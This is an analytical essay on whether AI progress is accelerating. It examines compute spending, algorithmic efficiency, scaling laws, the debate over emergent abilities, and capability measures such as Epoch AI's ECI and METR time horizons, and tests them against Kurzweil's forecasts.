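Computation per dollar grows by about 43% a year, close to the measured improvement in chips, and spending accounts for 78% of the growth in training compute. Spending's share is nearly the same in chip sales data, where it accounts for three-quarters of a fortyfold increase in the computing power bought each quarter. Quarterly spending rose from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, a factor of 16, while each dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing power.

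The smooth curve for training compute therefore mostly reflects investors' willingness to pay. With constant budgets, training compute would grow about 35-fold in ten years, compared with almost ten millionfold at the recent pace. Budgets cannot keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $525 billion in five years, and would exceed the world economy's yearly output in less than ten.

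The spending boom also tests Kurzweil's equations, in which the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to spending. Spending on all computing has risen much less than spending on AI chips, so the equations don't predict a sixteenfold increase in that rate. But the price-performance of AI chips shows no lasting acceleration, even though their makers now have far more money for research.

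### Better algorithms

Developers also learn to get the same result from less computation, through better network designs, cleaner training text and improved training methods. If a model from last year needed 3 × 10^25 operations to reach a given level of skill and a new one needs 10^25, efficiency has tripled. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency grows about 3x a year, with a range of 2x to 6x. Training compute grows 5x a year, so the two together increase effective compute about 15x a year. Effective compute is the amount of computation that last year's methods would have needed for the same result.

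Published estimates of efficiency gains vary widely, up to 60x a year, largely because they measure different things. Some hold fixed a network's error at predicting ordinary text, which is hard to reduce except by making the network better. Others hold fixed a benchmark score, which developers can raise by training on similar problems. Estimates also differ in which computation they count. Suppose a small model learns from the answers of a large one and matches last year's best system with a sixtieth of that system's training compute. Counting only the small model's training gives a sixtyfold gain, but much of the computation went into training the large one. The length of the period also matters, because an error of a factor of four in the total gain over two years becomes an error of a factor of two in the yearly rate.

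Once one company has shown that something is possible, others can also aim directly at it, so the cost of matching an old result may fall much faster than the cost of reaching a new one. The high estimates are therefore a poor guide to how fast the frontier moves. The available estimates are also too imprecise to show whether algorithmic progress is accelerating, because the yearly rate could double from 3x to 6x and still lie within Epoch AI's range.

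Algorithmic progress gives Kurzweil a partial defence. At 3x a year, a little over four years of it would make up for a hundredfold shortfall in hardware. Hardware and algorithms together improve about 4.5-fold a year, while his 2005 curve currently requires only a little more than twofold. But he derived his dates by comparing machines' raw calculations with a brain's, and an algorithm three times more efficient than last year's is not necessarily three times closer to a brain. Defending 2045 on these grounds therefore means replacing his derivation with a different one.

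### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

The cost that matters to users is the cost of running a finished model. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. A lower price per token may not make a job cheaper, because reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. If the price per token drops tenfold and a new model uses thirty times as many tokens, the job costs three times as much. If the model succeeds only half the time, each success costs twice as much as a single attempt, plus the cost of paying a person to check the work.

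*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had been possible only with more expensive models. These findings are compatible because an ability that is expensive when new becomes cheap within a year or two, while the newest abilities stay expensive.

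Dividing their figures by the improvement in hardware, between 1.35x and 1.49x a year, leaves a factor of about 3.4 to 7.4 for better algorithms, thinner profit margins and everything else. That overlaps with Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress and is far below 60x. How fast AI spreads through the economy depends on how quickly existing abilities become cheap, whereas an argument about runaway progress depends on the cost of the next advance. Benchmark scores don't show that cost unless it is reported with them.

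### Physical and financial limits

Of the three factors, the length of training runs will probably stop growing first. A developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date must choose when to start training. A longer run does more computation, but it begins with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective computation from a run of length L is proportional to L · e^(−gL), which is greatest at L = 1/g. With algorithms improving 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

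That is also Epoch AI's median estimate of the longest sensible training run. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and on that trend they will reach the limit around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the longest sensible run, because developers would gain more by waiting for better algorithms. If algorithms improved 6x a year, the limit would be less than six months.

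According to Epoch AI, the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If a single training run used all of Hyperion for nine months, with each H100-equivalent performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, it would perform about 3.5 × 10^28 operations, seventy times as many as Grok 4's training run. At fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, training runs would reach that size in early 2028, before the Hyperion run could finish. Known construction plans are therefore barely large enough to sustain the trend, and only if Meta or a competitor devotes an entire site to one model.

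Another year of fivefold growth would require the equivalent of about 18 million H100s. Today's largest sites draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. At the same efficiency, this much computing power would need around twelve gigawatts. Newer chips will reduce that, and developers can spread a training run over several sites. But a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so work on capacity for early 2029 has to begin by early 2027. Epoch AI still expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

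The supply of chips is a tighter constraint than any single site. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, its share of the world's capacity doubles every year. A run that used 1% of that capacity would need all of it in less than seven years. Running models for customers takes the same chips as training, and according to 2026 lecture slides from Stanford, its power use and cost could far exceed those of training by this year.

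Memory also limits a chip's speed, because the chip can only calculate as fast as numbers arrive from memory. The Stanford slides show memory falling furthest behind the old pace of Moore's law. High-bandwidth memory, stacked close to the processor, delivers more data per second but does not shorten the wait for each request. Price-performance figures based on a chip's peak speed, including Epoch AI's, leave out these delays. Human-written text is also limited, since people do not write five times as much each year. However, reinforcement learning lets developers use computation on automatically checked problems instead.

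The money available also limits how fast computing power can grow. At the end of 2025, buyers were spending about $240 billion a year on AI chips. If computing power is to grow 2.5-fold a year while each dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, spending on chips alone, excluding buildings, power and staff, passes $1 trillion a year in the second half of 2028 and reaches 5% of the world's present yearly output around the end of 2031.

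## How training compute turns into skill

More computing power supports Kurzweil's argument only if it makes machines more capable. Researchers have measured part of that link with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data or training compute. The error is usually the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. For each token, −ln p is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

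### Loss as a power of compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters (another word for weights) to 1.5 billion. When they split the training compute C sensibly between a larger network and more text, the loss L followed a power law:

L = (C0 / C)^0.05

C0 is a constant. This is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the measurements stayed close to it over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The network's shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

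Under this formula, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. The formula also lets the loss fall to zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict every next word in a text with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve would have to flatten eventually.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

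L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The loss above E is the reducible loss, which larger models and more text can remove.

Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to spend a larger compute budget. Kaplan's team had advised that, with ten times the compute, developers should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as the existing model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Forecasters had expected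 the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher is good evidence of smooth returns because the researchers derived their advice mostly from much smaller models before testing it, although they could afford only one such comparison.

Later work changed the numbers more than the shape of the curve. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the disagreement to the earlier team's small models and its way of counting parameters. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a published chart and found that the original fit was wrong, largely because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, with a loss floor of 1.82. The corrected formula puts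 the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, while the original formula implied about 70. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), some developers now deliberately go far above that ratio, because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run.

The smooth curve also describes only well-tuned models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the settings that developers choose before training, such as how strongly each error changes the weights. When they tried only four combinations for each model size, they found no scaling law. With 256 combinations, results from models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of one with 268 million. But they warn that small errors compound in longer extrapolations. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their data, so a straight line fitted to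 small models gives different predictions from one fitted to large models.

### What it costs to halve the error

When developers divide compute well between parameters and data, the two exponents in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula combine into one for compute:

0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) = 0.15

The corrected exponents give 0.18. Image recognition shows a similar pattern. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues collected data from more than 1,000 research papers and found that the computation needed had grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement in performance. Statistical theory requires only the fourth power, and they took this gap as a sign that better algorithms might still be found.

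| Study | Error | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Whole loss, no floor | 0.05 | about 1,000,000x |
| Thompson and colleagues | Image classification errors | 0.11 | about 500x |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible loss | 0.15 | about 90x |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Reducible loss | 0.18 | about 50x |

The million-fold figure would apply to the reducible loss only if its exponent were also 0.05, but that exponent is three times higher in the later fits. Much of the difference comes from the floor. On the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Fifty times more compute would lower the loss to 1.90. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token would rise from 13.9% to 15.0%, while a perfect predictor would reach 16.2%. The floor estimate has a standard error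 of 0.03, about a fifth of the reducible loss, so the formula becomes unreliable for models much better than Chinchilla.

Under a power law, reducible loss declines exponentially when compute grows exponentially. At the current fivefold annual growth in training compute, the reducible loss halves every 2.4 years. Better algorithms bring the growth of effective compute to about 15-fold a year, which shortens the halving time to 1.4 years. If budgets stayed constant and algorithms didn't improve, cheaper chips would halve the loss every 11 years. Scaling laws are thus the best evidence that progress in deep learning is smooth, but they give no reason to expect acceleration. The same percentage cut in reducible loss always takes the same multiple of compute, and most of that multiple has come from higher spending.

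Thompson and colleagues calculated that reducing the error rate on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, to 5% would take 10^28 operations and cost $100 billion. They expected such costs to be prohibitive, and thought researchers would either find more efficient methods or let progress on these problems languish.

Developers found more efficient methods and also spent far more. The calculation of 10^28 operations is about twenty times as large as Grok 4's training run, and Meta's planned Hyperion data center could do it in under three months. At late-2025 prices, it would use up roughly $3 billion worth of chips, assuming they run at a third of their top 16-bit speed for four years. Thompson and colleagues measured real diminishing returns, but the cost did not stop progress as soon as they predicted.

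### Small errors and long tasks

A model that predicts text slightly better may be able to do much more, because many useful tasks require a long series of steps to all go right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. Raising p from 90% to 99% increases the chance of completing a 50-step task from about 0.5% to about 60%.

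| Success per step | Success on a 50-step task | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 36.4% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 693 steps |

The last column comes from a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025). The longest task a model completes with success rate s is ln s / ln p steps, where p is its chance of getting each step right. For s = 50%, that is about 0.69 divided by the failure rate per step, so halving the failure rate doubles the length of the task. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to argue that language models are doomed, because even with a small error rate, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. Sinha and colleagues conclude instead that gains in accuracy that look small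 near 100% greatly increase the length of task a model can complete.

Task length grows hyperbolically with accuracy, not with time. It goes to infinity as accuracy approaches 100%. If the failure rate falls by the same percentage every year, task length grows exponentially. A finite-time singularity would require the failure rate to reach zero on a definite date.

It is also unclear how closely the failure rate per step follows the loss. If the two fell in proportion, task length would double every 1.4 to 2.4 years at current rates of investment. But Sinha and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the length of software tasks doubled every seven months. Either the failure rate falls much faster than the loss, or the models benefit from something the simple formula leaves out, such as correcting their own mistakes.

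Sinha and colleagues tested whether steps are independent by giving models a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, and larger models completed more turns before making a mistake. But the best of this group, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

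The models became less accurate as the job went on, partly because their earlier mistakes led to new ones. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes. Larger models still had this problem, but reasoning models did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

The researchers also measured how many additions frontier reasoning models could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would get about 99.99% of steps right and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95%, a difference that a test of single steps would hardly detect. But adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and a model could in theory do many of the additions in parallel. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their test necessary for long real-world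 tasks, but not sufficient.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether larger models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, as quoted in *Emergence* (2025). In its examples, models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and then improve steeply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that the earlier scaling laws had not predicted these improvements.

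Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring method had produced many of the jumps. Suppose a model has to calculate a ten-digit number, and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. As the model's accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A test that gave credit for each digit would show steady progress. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the published results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some jumps might be real.

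This explanation makes the jumps less mysterious, but they are just as important to users. Someone who needs a ten-digit number can't use an answer with only nine correct digits, so a model can improve smoothly and still become useful suddenly.

It also doesn't explain every case. Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size and found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold. As quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they reported that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point." Other researchers have found abrupt changes within a single training run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 networks in which every network with more than one layer suddenly became better at using the preceding text after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.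 The transition is real, but frontier models pass that point very early in training, so it is weak evidence about jumps between generations of models.

Scoring methods explain many of the jumps, but individual skills remain hard to forecast because they follow different patterns, not all of them simple. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on a task closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, found that some skills improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. They trained a neural network to extend the accuracy curves of partly trained models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a logistic formula.

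Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same text to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. A forecaster may still predict the next model's loss accurately without knowing which new tasks that model will be able to do. Developers also keep changing their training text, which weakens the link between loss and ability.

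### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The scaling laws above describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict existing text. Reasoning models also use compute for reinforcement learning and for longer reasoning before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate thousands of tokens and receive only one verdict, right or wrong, whereas in pretraining it receives a correction for every token.

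Reasoning before answering helps because the model can write down intermediate results and build on them. In Sinha and colleagues' test, the large model DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions in one turn when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, did more than 100. Taking the most common of several answers helped only slightly, so most of the benefit came from working through the steps in order.

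The philosopher Toby Ord argues that longer reasoning produced much of the recent rapid improvement, and that progress will slow when developers can no longer extend it so quickly. Others make the same argument about reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 99 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning to 10 units raises total compute by only 9%, and increasing it to 100 units roughly doubles the total. The next tenfold increase, to 1,000 units, makes the total 5.5 times larger. A developer can therefore scale up a new method very quickly while it uses a small share of total compute, but after that the method can grow only about as fast as the total.

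Longer answers also bring diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in length brings the same gain, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens brings two such gains, and getting two more requires a million tokens. Users pay for the extra tokens with every question, whereas the developer pays for training once.

This argument is convincing about the speed of the initial gains, but it doesn't imply that progress stops afterwards. Models keep the abilities they have gained, and the price of a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which makes longer answers more affordable. Reinforcement learning brought large gains while using only a small share of training compute. If developers find another method like it, they could make rapid progress again without a matching rise in spending, which would fit Kurzweil's picture of successive S-curves.

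### Marcus's objections

In his March 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of scaling, argued that scaling laws describe how well models predict words, which is not the same as comprehension. He also argued that the laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had.

The replies to the article contained little argument. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) quotes LeCun's joke that cars with AI-powered driving assistance were not hitting walls either, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Two months after the article, Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, declared that the game was over and only scale mattered now.

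Marcus is still partly right on the second point. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurable properties of text to calculate how fast the loss falls with more data: how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more context. The calculation matched the results of models trained on two collections of text. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found scaling laws even in networks trained on random walks, where the data contain no power law. Researchers still don't agree on why scaling laws hold, so they have no agreed way of knowing where the laws will stop.

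The first point also holds in a weaker form, since the loss is a poor guide to individual skills. But better prediction may still bring useful skills. Marcus reviewed his own article in 2024, in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, and conceded that scaling had "undeniably helped", although he marked nearly all of his original claims as still true.

In February 2025 he went further and declared that pure scaling had failed. One of his main examples was xAI's Grok 3, which used 15 times as much compute as Grok 2 and still made elementary mistakes. But under the corrected formula, 15 times more compute removes only about 38% of the reducible loss. We should therefore expect a better model that still makes elementary mistakes, so Grok 3 is not evidence that the scaling law had broken down.

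Marcus was right that developers would need more than larger pretraining runs, and by then they had already turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But his judgement that companies were making only "mild improvements" now looks wrong. GPT-5, which OpenAI released six months later, completed 2,176 additions in one turn, while DeepSeek-V3 completed fewer than four when answering directly. That is a large gain in the kind of reliability he considered missing. He also doubted that reasoning models would do as well outside mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Addition tests can't settle that, because their answers are just as easy to check.

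## How AI capability is measured

Unlike loss, skill has no agreed unit, so a growth curve for skill means little until someone has justified its vertical axis. The choice of axis can change the shape of a curve. For example, earthquakes of magnitude 5, 6 and 7 form a straight line when plotted by magnitude, but an exponential curve when plotted by how far the ground moves at a given distance, which increases tenfold with each step. Seismologists can use either chart because they know what each scale measures.

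The two best-known charts of AI progress have different shapes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's score for general capability, rises in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, rises roughly exponentially.

### Scores on a single benchmark

Benchmark scores have a ceiling of 100% and a floor of zero, or about 25% on a test with four options per question, where a model can guess. Each test is therefore informative only over a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the earliest GPT models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although some were clearly better than others. At the other extreme, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. According to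 Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the test to separate them.

Scores on any one benchmark follow an S-curve over time, so neither the steep middle nor the flat top is evidence that AI capability is accelerating or reaching a limit.

Faulty questions can also put the real ceiling below 100%. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming, consists of 500 real software problems, with automatic tests to check whether a model's solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these (about 82) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, so a model that solved all 500 problems correctly could still be marked wrong on about one in six. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which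 raises scores without any gain in skill. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

### Item response theory and the ECI

Examiners had a similar problem long before AI. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* recounts, psychologists developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to AI models, and their method is the basis of the ECI:

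score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%.

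If models gain one unit of capability a year, starting three units below the difficulty of a benchmark with α = 1, their yearly scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gain grows from 7 points to 23 and then shrinks back to 7, although capability rises at a constant rate.

The formula also lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and α is 1 for both. A is then two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the two benchmarks are three units apart. If model B took only the easy benchmark and scored 50%, and model C took only the hard one and scored 73%, then C is four units ahead of B.

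Real data never fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They gave the program no release dates or training compute figures, so the roughly straight rise they found in frontier capability over time was not built into the method.

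The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to zero and its slope to one, while Epoch AI scales the published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. An ECI of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 15% more capable than one with an ECI of 130.

A single number also hides specialisation. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164 on the software version. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes.

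### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The current version of the test has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

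METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. For tasks without reliable timings, METR relies mainly on expert estimates. METR then gives the AI model the tools it needs and has it attempt each task several times. A program marks each attempt as a success or failure.

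For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 80%. Because σ(x) is 0.8 when x is ln 4, this horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), with natural logarithms throughout.

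Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two values imply a β of about 0.6. The same curve predicts success on 98% of one-minute tasks, 91% of 15-minute tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans 12 hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish such tasks much faster. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and somebody who knows the project would need less time. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and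 had mixed results on the rest.

### One trend on two scales

Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons. The best match was

h = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with h in minutes. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Raising C by 0.19 units doubles h. On the published ECI scale, a doubling corresponded to about 5 points when Epoch AI launched the index.

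| Model | Capability C | Measured 50% horizon (minutes) | Base-2 logarithm of the horizon | Horizon implied by C (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 5 | 2.3 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 60 | 5.9 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 101 | 6.7 | 43 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 121 | 6.9 | 108 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 214 | 7.7 | 181 |

(The horizons come from METR's January 2026 update, while the formula uses its earlier figures.)

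From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the capability column rises by about one unit, while the horizon grows 61-fold. Capability rose by 0.62 units from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by only 0.43 from there to GPT-5, but the horizon grew by 56 minutes in the first step and 154 minutes in the second. Which step was larger therefore depends on the choice of scale.

The two measures agree so well partly because they use nearly the same formula. METR's equation is the ECI equation with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR uses the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. If ECI capability rises linearly, the time horizon has to rise exponentially.

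This similarity has led some critics to suspect that the exponential trend is built into the method. *How to game the METR plot* argues that it follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. But METR also tried methods that assume no particular curve, such as a rolling average of success rates, and for Opus 4.6 the 50% horizons from all reasonable methods differed by a factor of only about 1.5. Estimates for other models were generally less sensitive to the choice of method. Differences that small can't produce a 61-fold increase. The exponential depends instead on the suite's task lengths being spread over a logarithmic scale, from seconds to many hours, and on newer models continuing to solve longer tasks.

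### The objection that no scale has meaningful intervals

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes both charts. It argues that claims of steady or accelerating progress require an interval scale, on which one unit always stands for the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Saying that something has doubled also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks.

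Epoch AI says that the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay argues that these equal steps come from the function σ. With σ and a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark and going from 88% to 95% each count as one unit. If the score instead rose in a straight line between 0% and 100%, the first step would be more than three times as large as the second. Ho and colleagues tested a straight-line version and found that it fitted the data equally well, with an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for σ. If each benchmark can have a differently shaped curve, the data determine only the order of the models. The essay concedes that changing the function would barely alter the broad shape of the ECI chart, so this part of the objection mainly affects comparisons between individual models.

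The essay's argument about how people choose benchmarks is more damaging. Researchers write new tests to separate the models of the day, so the tests change as the models do. According to the essay, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Many of the new tests involve mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which suit reasoning models especially well. METR's suite also combines a set of very short tasks with sets of longer ones, and the longer ones may separate models more sharply. The apparent speed-up around 2024 could therefore be a distortion in both charts. The essay calls its evidence for this far from conclusive, but it is enough to show that the two charts do not independently confirm each other.

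Time horizons do have a true zero, and a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, but the essay argues that capability can't be proportional to task length. METR's corrected time horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

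The essay suggests that the exponential trend in task length reflects how people work more than how AI improves. The time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, and a more able person is faster by a constant factor. A child may need a minute for a multiplication that an adult recalls in a second, but few people would call the adult sixty times better at mathematics. On this view, a steady gain in ability produces an exponential gain in task length for people as well as machines.

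The claim that AI capability is growing exponentially therefore has no fixed meaning. If a measure C rises in a straight line, e^C rises exponentially, and nothing in the data shows which one to call "capability". The choice of measure also affects forecasts, because people tend to extend whichever line looks simplest. Suppose that the time horizon went from two hours to four in the past year. If we extend this trend as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, the horizon reaches 32 hours in three more years, but on an ordinary chart it takes fourteen.

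### What task length is good for

Task length is less vulnerable to this objection than the ECI, because an hour of human work means something outside the test. Employers pay for hours, and they can understand a doubling of task length without a theory of intelligence. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors defends the measure on similar grounds, as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people. He argues that any single horizon is imprecise, but horizons that span several orders of magnitude still show the rate of improvement.

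This defence supports a narrower claim than "AI is improving exponentially". The tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. In its note, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over, since some jobs require success rates above 98%, and a more capable model may fail in ways that take people longer to fix. Human hours don't always predict how difficult a task is for a model. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate.

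The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are much shorter, citing data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. He writes that the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart predict. Such data are closer to what employers care about, but the companies choose what to publish, and a few months is a short time to measure a growth rate.

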